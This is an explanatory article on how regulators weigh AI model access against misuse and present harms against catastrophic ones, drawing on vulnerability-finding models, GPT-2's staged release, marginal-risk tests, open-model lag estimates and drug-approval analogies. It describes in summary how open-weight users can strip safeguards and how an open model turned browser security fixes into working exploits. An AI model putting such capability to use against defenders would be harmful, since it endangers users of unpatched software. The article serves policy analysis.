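# Access, safety, and present versus future harms: how regulators set priorities for AI

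## What do regulators trade off when they set AI priorities?

AI regulation is the set of laws, agency powers and official standards that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence does without losing its benefits. Regulators repeatedly face two choices. The first is who may use an AI model, in what form (a chat service, a programming interface or downloadable files) and on what conditions. Wide access helps both legitimate users and people who mean harm. The second is how to divide limited staff, money and political attention between harms that AI has already caused, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and catastrophes that have not happened.

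### Two decisions

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic did not want to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to everyone. It was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

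Software maintainers who learn of such a flaw can repair it, but criminals can also use it to break in. Selling the model to everyone would have let any small firm check its own code, but it would also have equipped attackers before the repairs were ready. Withholding the model entirely would have left the flaws in place until a rival's model found them, which Anthropic expected to happen soon. The company chose a middle course and gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

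Those partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), which took the figure from Anthropic's survey of some of the partners. But finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its own scans had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October, and that its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

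The access trade-off is that widening access to a model increases both legitimate use and misuse, so someone has to decide where to stop. The relevant measure of harm is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. If a hacker can use a model that anyone can download to find the same flaw Mythos would find, withholding Mythos does not protect people from that hacker.

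Suppose an agency has money for ten more inspectors. It could have them audit hiring software, which would give them plenty to do. New York City regulates such software under Local Law 144. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search for signs of compliance in which researchers found 14 bias audit reports among 267 employers with open jobs in the city. That count doesn't show how many of the other employers used software that the law covers. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", faulting the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

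They would also have plenty of work testing frontier models. The US government's testing centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had no permanent head in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research.

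The priority trade-off is between these two postings. Discrimination by hiring software is a present harm, meaning that it has already occurred and researchers have documented it. Much of what model testers look for is potential harm, meaning harm that experts forecast but that has not yet occurred at the scale they fear. The most severe forecasts concern catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale, and existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Authors set different thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the term means little unless the threshold is stated.

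The postings are hard to compare because their results look so different. An auditor can count the employers checked and the applicants wrongly turned away. A tester who finds nothing may have examined a safe model or missed the danger in an unsafe one, and the value of the work depends on the probability of an event with no track record. Waiting for a track record is also risky, since the first event recorded could be the disaster. Policy writers call this the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before evidence is firm and waiting until harm may have been done. In practice, the two kinds of work compete for a single agency's payroll or a legislature's time, since nobody moves staff from a city consumer department to a federal laboratory.

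### Forms of access, and which steps a developer can take back

Access to an AI model comes in degrees, though people often argue as if a model were either open or closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) rejects that dichotomy as false and uses six levels from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023): fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, reachable through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Regulators mostly argue over four broader forms of access.

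If a developer does not release a model, only its own staff use it. Outsiders cannot check the model for bias or danger, and any power it confers stays with the company. The developer can still share the benefits by running the model itself and handing over the results. For example, Anthropic scans code free of charge for open-source software projects that request it and sends the maintainers bug reports.

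Vetted access gives a model, or its riskier functions, only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, as Reuters described it in October 2026, has three tiers:

- **Defense** covers work such as analysing malicious software. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws may apply.
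- **Red Team** adds authorised attacks on a system to test it. Individuals cannot apply, only organisations.
- **Specialized** carries the fewest restrictions and serves a small group that tests power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets each member together with the US government.

A public service opens the model to anyone with an account, through a chat page or a programming interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can log what people do, limit how fast they do it and close accounts. The developer can also add safeguards, which are technical measures to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests (false refusals) and sometimes let harmful ones through (missed misuses).

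The last form is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training. This form gives researchers the most freedom, but the developer can no longer see who is using the model or how. Users can weaken or remove the safeguards, as Solaiman noted, although most people don't own enough computing hardware to run the largest models. A fully open release adds the training data and code.

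A developer can reverse every step in widening access to an AI model except publishing its weights. It can cut off future use by expelling a vetted user or switching off a public service, though users will still know about any flaws they have found. Restricting downloads of the weights to approved people gives only weak protection, because one approved person can copy the files to others. Weights can also leak before a developer publishes them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Developers use staged release mainly because they cannot undo publication. They open a model to successively larger groups and check the effects after each stage, while they can still stop.

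### Who decides

Developers make most access decisions, usually on terms they write themselves. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, raises the questions of who sets the tiers in tiered access schemes, what published criteria they use, and what recourse excluded applicants have. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers instead, sorting users by purpose.

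Legislators set the duties of developers and the businesses that use their models. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a law on frontier models, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how the state implements it will matter well beyond California. The European Union's AI Act covers both ends of the priority trade-off. It regulates high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, and it places extra safety duties on systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models above a certain level of capability. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models.

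Sector regulators apply the law in their own field, as New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does for hiring software. In the United States, many of them work with statutes that predate the technology. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the federal government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency.

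National security officials have become involved in AI regulation mainly over access to models, most abruptly in June 2026, when the US government used export controls against two new Anthropic models. AI safety institutes, such as the American CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and advise. Their influence depends a good deal on companies' cooperation, since companies have shared details with CAISI voluntarily. RUSI contrasts the AI Office's published legal powers with a 2026 US executive order that uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government may preview before release.

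### Why the two trade-offs are separate

People who worry about catastrophe do not necessarily want to restrict access to models, nor do people who worry about discrimination necessarily want open access. A company that bars users from making sexual deepfakes, fake sexual images of real people, restricts access to a function because of a present harm. A company that reserves advanced biology functions for vetted laboratories does so because of a potential harm, engineered pathogens. Much regulatory work does not affect access at all. For example, an employer that must publish a bias audit can go on using the same software.

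People hold positions in all four combinations. OpenAI explained why it was withholding a language model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and the machine-learning site fast.ai made the case for release the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Fast.ai later published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to a warning signed by several heads of AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had announced that warning in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

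| | Main worry: familiar harms | Main worry: severe or catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrower access** | OpenAI in February 2019, withholding GPT-2 over fake news, spam and abuse | *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, advising against unrestricted release of the most capable models |
| **Wider access** | fast.ai, which published a case for releasing GPT-2 and later questioned the urgency of extinction risk | Sam Altman of OpenAI, who signed the extinction warning while his company offered ChatGPT to the public |

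Some of these examples fit the categories only roughly. Spam and online abuse were familiar in 2019, but a language model's contribution to them was still a forecast. The 2019 fast.ai essay set out one side of the argument without claiming to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. Altman's version of wide access was a public service, with OpenAI keeping the weights. A view on access usually concerns a particular model at a particular time, as OpenAI's appearance in both rows illustrates.

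### From GPT-2 to Bletchley

The release of GPT-2 was the first widely discussed test of the dispute over access. OpenAI had trained the model on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and it could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, the company announced that it would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It published a version with 124 million parameters instead. Larger versions followed in May (355 million) and August (774 million), and the full model came out in November. Selected partners studied the larger versions before they were released to the public.

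According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. They suspected a bid for publicity and complained that they could not verify results without the model. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start a norm. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his replica despite OpenAI's plan, but changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

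The partners' findings gave OpenAI reasons both for caution and for release. In research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, and OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious. Three months later, a further Cornell survey scored the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI counted the small difference as a reason to release, which is an argument from marginal risk, though OpenAI did not use that term. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This could mean that the delay worked, but it could equally mean that the model was too weak to be worth misusing.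 OpenAI itself thought misuse would become more likely as such systems grew more reliable.

OpenAI's stated reasons in 2019 did not include the risk of extinction. That risk became prominent in the spring of 2023, first through a March open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a temporary halt to development, and then through public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, an eminent AI scientist. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied on 15 May that the dangers of AI were already here and deserved the attention instead. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. In the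 accompanying press release, the center also called it crucial to address the harms that people were already experiencing, but the dispute that followed tended to overlook this point.

The fast.ai reply appeared the next day. In June the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* joined in with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes its closing lines and criticises it as careless about risk. Others refused to choose between present and future harms. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for *Time* that August, that concern about doomsday was no reason to neglect present harms.

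In November 2023 the British government convened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments that attended commissioned a recurring scientific review of general-purpose AI, its risks and how to make it safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, continues that review.

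## What does broad access to AI bring, and who loses when it is restricted?

A government that restricts an AI model can usually name the harm it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. The losses from restriction fall on many people, often in small amounts, and are harder to add up. Supporters of broad access point to five benefits: direct use, defence against attacks, independent research and scrutiny, competition, and adaptation to languages and places that large developers neglect. Researchers have measured the benefits of direct use much more thoroughly than the other four.

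### The evidence for each benefit

Much of the evidence on direct use comes from education, where test scores give researchers a common yardstick. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutor among 2,383 participants answering questions from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI answered 56% of test questions correctly after a study session, and access to AI added another 7 percentage points. The advantage later faded, and students with AI were more likely to break the rules of the test, so some of it may not have been learning. Across 14 other studies, the same paper puts the average gain at 0.19 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.19 would move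 a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.)

The most striking evidence that access to AI helps cyber defence is the many software flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Claude Mythos Preview. Those partners were a small, selected group, so their success supports giving access to defenders but is weak evidence for giving it to everyone. In *Cut Off*, Leicht describes cybersecurity start-ups and allied governments reading the list of partners and finding only a limited selection of American corporations. They had systems to protect too, and no one can count the flaws they would have found with access.

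Independent researchers need access to AI models to check developers' claims about them. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards that handed risky requests to an older model. Anthropic notified users when this happened, except in cases of suspected distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. A researcher who set off that safeguard would have been studying the older model without knowing it. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic made the switch visible two days after the release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The Center, a Washington think tank, argues that open models let outsiders reproduce results and spot faults that a single company's staff might miss, but it offers no measurements of how often this happens.

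The economic case for competition rests on analogy. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledge that few studies have examined the economic effects of open-weight models specifically. They turn instead to research on open-source software, including an econometric study that projects it will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. The comparison probably overstates the benefits of open-weight models, because a spreadsheet program costs almost nothing to run, while a large model needs expensive chips.

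The evidence that access helps people adapt AI to their needs is slightly more direct. The Stimson Center argues that developers outside the West can tailor open models cheaply to local needs, whereas closed models often cost more and adapt less well. Özcan and her co-authors cite a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub links the surge indirectly to open AI tools. Language also seems to matter in the classroom. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics tutor available to 6,000 pupils in Arizona that spoke Spanish and six other languages. It appeared to reach pupils still learning English, who are often hard to engage. Pupils who used it regularly scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who did not, but they may simply have been more motivated.

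### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials published in 2026 show how much the benefit of AI can vary once people have access to it. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) describes a trial of Google's Gemini model in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, in Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland, whose provost wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students.

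| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils in remedial mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors |
| **Length** | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| **What researchers randomised** | Classrooms | Grades within each school | Instructors |
| **Comparison group** | Ordinary mathematics lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
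| **Use** | 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours requested | The median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students tried it |
| **Effect, in standard deviations** | +0.26 in mathematics | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in mathematics | −0.37 in final grades, among sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers built the tutor into their lessons. They introduced the topic, had pupils work through it in pairs with Gemini, then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in both groups received the same day of training, so the training alone cannot explain the result. Google credits the teachers as much as the software. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and score the tests, and the scorers did not know which pupils had used Gemini. The result is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

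The Tennessee pupils could open Khanmigo with one click during mandatory sessions, but they mostly ignored it. The median pupil asked the tutor for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages pupils sent were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The gains were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy's exercises without AI, and Oreopoulos and Low think the practice probably produced most of them.

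The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. A conference version of the study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Perhaps the tutor replaced work that would have taught students more. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts this because so few students used the tutor. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one.

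Arithmetic supports his doubt. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the assistant harmed only the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to fall by nearly two standard deviations on average, which is implausibly large. With only 15 instructors in each group, differences in how they taught or graded could account for part of the gap. The trial is a good reason not to assume that an AI assistant will help, but it is weak evidence that this one lowered grades.

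A larger trial suggests that course design matters. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built AI activities for their own classes. Some made coaches that asked questions before giving answers, and others had students interview simulated business partners. Students sat exams without AI, and their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level. The trial was too small to show which activities worked. Limits on a tool can also help its users. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 did worse in later exams, while a version restricted to tutoring avoided this harm.

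The benefits were also uneven. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already strong in mathematics gained the most. In Maryland, students whose parents had not attended university had estimated losses more than twice as large as those of other students.

For a regulator, the most important feature of these trials may be that they used models already available to the public. Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o, and the Sierra Leone trial used successive versions of Gemini Pro. Withholding an advanced hacking model from the public would have taken nothing from these students. The loss from a restriction is the counterpart of marginal risk. It is the difference between what people could do with the withheld model and what they can do with the best model still available to them.

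### Drug approval and the victims nobody counts

In November 1981 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved timolol, a heart drug, for preventing second heart attacks. Researchers had published the decisive trial seven months earlier, and the FDA estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. From this, Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, calculated that 4,000 to 5,800 people died unnecessarily during the review. Their relatives had no particular reason to blame the agency. The victims of thalidomide, by contrast, were easy for everyone to see. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide before 1962, though the FDA had kept it off the American market.

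A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by refusing or delaying a good one. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a page on a website critical of the agency, says that the mistake of approving a bad drug tends to get corrected, since patients fall ill and doctors notice, while refusing a good drug produces no such signal. Officials who expect blame only for approving bad drugs have a reason to be too cautious. However, *When Public Health Goes Wrong* cites Carpenter and Ting's argument that withdrawing a drug does not prove the FDA was wrong to approve it, because the review may have had no way of detecting the side effect.

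Economists have tried to measure the hidden losses. The classic study, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), examined a 1962 law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The number of new chemical compounds reaching the market fell from about 42 a year to 16. Peltzman estimated that the lost benefits outweighed the money saved by not buying useless drugs, leaving consumers as badly off as if they had paid a 5–10% tax on medicines. The study did not count the law's effects on safety. Gieringer objected that the decline began before the law took effect and that a decline also occurred in other countries.

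Later evidence also supports faster drug review. In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) studied a policy, begun in 1992, under which drug companies pay fees in return for faster reviews. They estimated that the policy's benefit to society was $18–31 billion and that the cost of reduced safety was at most $5.6–16.6 billion. These estimates depend on heavy assumptions, but they suggest that delay does harm.

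The comparison with AI is imperfect in several ways, but it fits best for a government official who reviews models before release. It fits a developer less well, because a company that withholds a model loses sales and so has a strong reason of its own not to be too cautious.

Because a drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it, Gieringer could propose replacing compulsory approval with clear warnings and letting patients choose. But a warning on an AI model that can hack would not protect a hospital whose records a user steals.

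Drug regulators also know what they are approving, because a company applies to sell a drug for particular diseases and the last stage of testing typically involves more than a thousand patients. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of uses, so a reviewer cannot consult a trial to learn how many people a month's delay would hurt. Those people may also have a close substitute, since a slightly weaker model is usually on sale. Heart patients in 1981 had less to fall back on, although doctors could have prescribed a related drug that the FDA had approved for other conditions.

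With AI, the harm from restriction can be easier to see than the harm from release. Someone who loses money to a fraud rarely learns whether an AI model wrote the message, whereas a security company that Anthropic left off its list knows exactly what it missed and can complain. Harmful releases also can't always be corrected, because nobody can recall published weights the way the FDA can withdraw a drug. The drug literature is good evidence that regulators should estimate the harm from refusal, but it doesn't show whether refusing or releasing a given model would do more harm.

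### Does restriction concentrate power?

Restricting access to a powerful model gives power to whoever decides who may use it. The Stimson Center argues that gated releases let a few companies decide who gets the best AI and how it answers, while export controls and government reviews give officials a way to pressure companies they dislike. Foreign users then depend on both the companies and the officials, as the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models showed. The Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but fears that the precedent will remain after the reason for the restriction has gone.

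Leicht worries about intelligence agencies in particular. An agency that gets early access to a model can learn which software flaws the model is about to expose, and exploit them before anyone repairs them. This is conjecture about what an agency would want, but there is a real conflict of interest, because the officials best able to judge a model capable of hacking may also have the most to gain from restricting access to it.

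The usual reply is that unrestricted release also favours the powerful, because published weights are of little use without computers to run them. A large bank could use thousands of copies of an open model to search its code, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be unable to run one. Among attackers, a hostile state would likewise gain more than a lone criminal. Leicht argues similarly that even after everyone has access to hosted models, many will be unable to afford enough tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge, to make good use of them.

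This reply is right about capacity, but it omits the protection that open weights give against being cut off. The volunteer can rent time on an open model from any of several hosting companies and switch to another if one closes the account or changes the model. Users of a closed model have no such alternative. A closed model may still serve them better in the short run. Anthropic gave away usage credits when it launched Project Glasswing, and for a maintainer with no hardware, free time on a strong closed model could be more useful than the weights of a weaker open one. But Anthropic can still withdraw that help, which is the Center's complaint.

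### Rationing for commercial reasons

A developer may limit access to a model for reasons unrelated to misuse, the simplest being a shortage of chips. Selling another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, so its maker wants as many customers as possible, but every answer from an AI model uses computing time that the developer could have sold to someone else or spent on research. Leicht reports that Anthropic was so short of capacity in 2026 that it sought space in the data centres of competitors, including xAI. He argues that efficiency gains make last year's abilities cheap, but that the newest models have kept getting more expensive to run. When supply is short, developers tend to serve the customers who can pay most.

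Copying is another reason to restrict access. A competitor with enough access can use distillation to train a cheaper model on the leader's outputs, which leaves the leader only a few months to recover its development costs. Leicht expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and narrower default access. They would use the same measures against criminals, so an outsider cannot easily tell which threat a restriction is meant to address. Fable 5's hidden safeguard raised this problem because it treated distillation as a risk alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

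The remedy depends on why access is restricted. If a developer is withholding a model until software makers fix flaws in their software, faster fixes will widen access sooner. Loosening safety rules would do little if the developer lacks the chips to serve more people. Leicht proposes building more data centres to ease the shortage, and suggests that American allies offer them cheap energy in exchange for guaranteed access to the best models. A company that broke the agreement would lose the power for its data centre. Countries without spare electricity would have much less to bargain with.

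## When does withholding a model prevent harm?

Withholding an AI model prevents harm only if the people who would misuse it cannot do the same damage some other way. Marginal risk is the harm expected if the developer releases the model minus the harm expected if it does not. Both estimates must account for other available tools and how defenders respond. For example, releasing a model that can write fraudulent emails adds almost no risk if free models already write them equally well and spam filters catch the new model's emails just as often.

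### A test in steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a test for open-weight models. An analyst first names the likely attackers, their resources and their method, then describes how much of the harm already happens without open models and what defences exist. The analyst can estimate how much harm the model adds only after these steps. The estimate must allow for new defences, including any the model itself may help to build, and the analyst should state the assumptions behind it. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those studies could not show that open models had made society less safe, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

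Kapoor and colleagues applied the test and rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws to attack but considerable for sexual deepfakes. In early 2024, attackers looking for flaws already had fuzzers (programs that feed unusual inputs to software until something breaks) and free attack kits. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully automated the search with an open model. People had long faked sexual images with Photoshop, but users could tune an open image model to a particular victim and pass it to others who had no skill. Many of these models ran on a phone or a laptop, where developers could not enforce safeguards.

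How large a risk looks depends on the baseline. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed weights, from smaller models and other technology, and from weights that are already public. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to monitor the risks, partly by measuring how far open models trail closed ones. It also recognised a version of the evidence dilemma, in which proof that a capability is dangerous may arrive only after someone has released a model that has it.

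Comparing each new model with the last one can hide a growing danger because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, small increases in risk can compound over successive releases. If every release added 5% to annual losses, no single one would look alarming, but ten in a row would raise losses by 63%. OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 resembled this pattern. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so the release added little to what was already available. But the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If every developer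 can justify a release by citing the previous developer's, none has a reason to stop. NTIA had warned against this reasoning, writing that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

Even a careful estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out the benefits of release, the downsides of withholding and unforeseen threats.

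### What changed after 2024

The low rating for software flaws has not lasted. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the Firefox web browser. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can study a security fix to find the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. This is direct evidence that an open model can do work that once needed a skilled attacker, though it comes from a research test, not a crime.

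Evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in attacks. One AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in a break-in. But Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall, because better detection could also explain the rise in recorded attacks.

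The evidence on biology has changed too. In 2024 NTIA reported that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could already find on the internet. Early trials mostly supported this. In a later trial described by Bengio and colleagues, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks chosen to resemble steps in acquiring a biological weapon. In another study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. These results make it hard to keep assuming that the marginal risk is zero, but they do not measure it. Building a weapon still requires obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how many people those barriers would stop.

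### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model usually only delays access to its abilities, because someone else will eventually offer them. A rival may sell a comparable model, or thieves may steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. A restriction most predictably stops working when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

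By one measure, open models catch up with closed ones in about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In October, Epoch AI published an estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

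Estimates of the lag differ partly because the tests measure different abilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, put the average lag since January at four months, well below Epoch AI's later figure for cybersecurity. An open model can evidently catch up in general ability before it catches up in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

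The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a model can do with an unfamiliar problem.

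Timing also affects the result. Raschka's figure describes a single day, and the gap between open and closed models is shortest just after a strong open release and lengthens when a closed developer moves ahead again. Averaging over several months smooths this out. All these estimates use only closed models that researchers can test, so they do not count stronger models that developers keep to themselves.

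For a model withheld because it can hack, the cybersecurity figures are the relevant ones, and a cautious planner would assume only four months, the low end of AISI's range. An open model that falls behind on tests may still be good enough to attack a poorly defended hospital. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, probably had the best cyber abilities of any open-weight model when it came out, though it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

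### What defenders do with a head start

The value of a head start depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a developer gives a model only to vetted defenders six months before attackers can get an equivalent. The defenders fix 100 flaws a month, and each fix averts $1 million of losses. Legitimate users without access lose $60 million a month because they have to use weaker models. The restriction then produces a net gain of $40 million a month, or $240 million over the six months.

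| Flaws fixed per month | Losses averted in six months | Cost to excluded users | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $600 million | $360 million | Gain of $240 million |
| 60 | $360 million | $360 million | Zero |
| 50 | $300 million | $360 million | Loss of $60 million |

In general, the net result is *T* × (*F* × *V* − *C*), where *T* is the length of the head start in months, *F* the number of fixes a month, *V* the loss that each fix averts and *C* the monthly cost to excluded users. A longer head start makes the gain or loss bigger but cannot turn a loss into a gain. The developer should therefore withhold the model only while the next month's fixes would avert more loss than the exclusion would cost users, which in this example requires more than 60 fixes.

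Repairs have been slow, at least in the open-source software that Anthropic scanned. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97. The security company VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models, and Infosecurity Magazine reported the results in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

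VulnCheck's review covered five months. If maintainers made the 217 fixes in that time, they averaged about 43 a month, which would be too few to justify the restriction in the example. At that rate, they would clear only about 300 of the 4,866 remaining reports during a seven-month head start, and would need more than nine years to clear them all.

However, the ledger understates what the restriction achieved. VulnCheck notes that the ledger covers only a small fraction of Anthropic's findings and contains discrepancies, and it does not count the repairs that large companies made to their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic is describing its own partners, but these results are what one would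 expect, because a company with a paid security team can act on many bug reports much sooner than a volunteer can.

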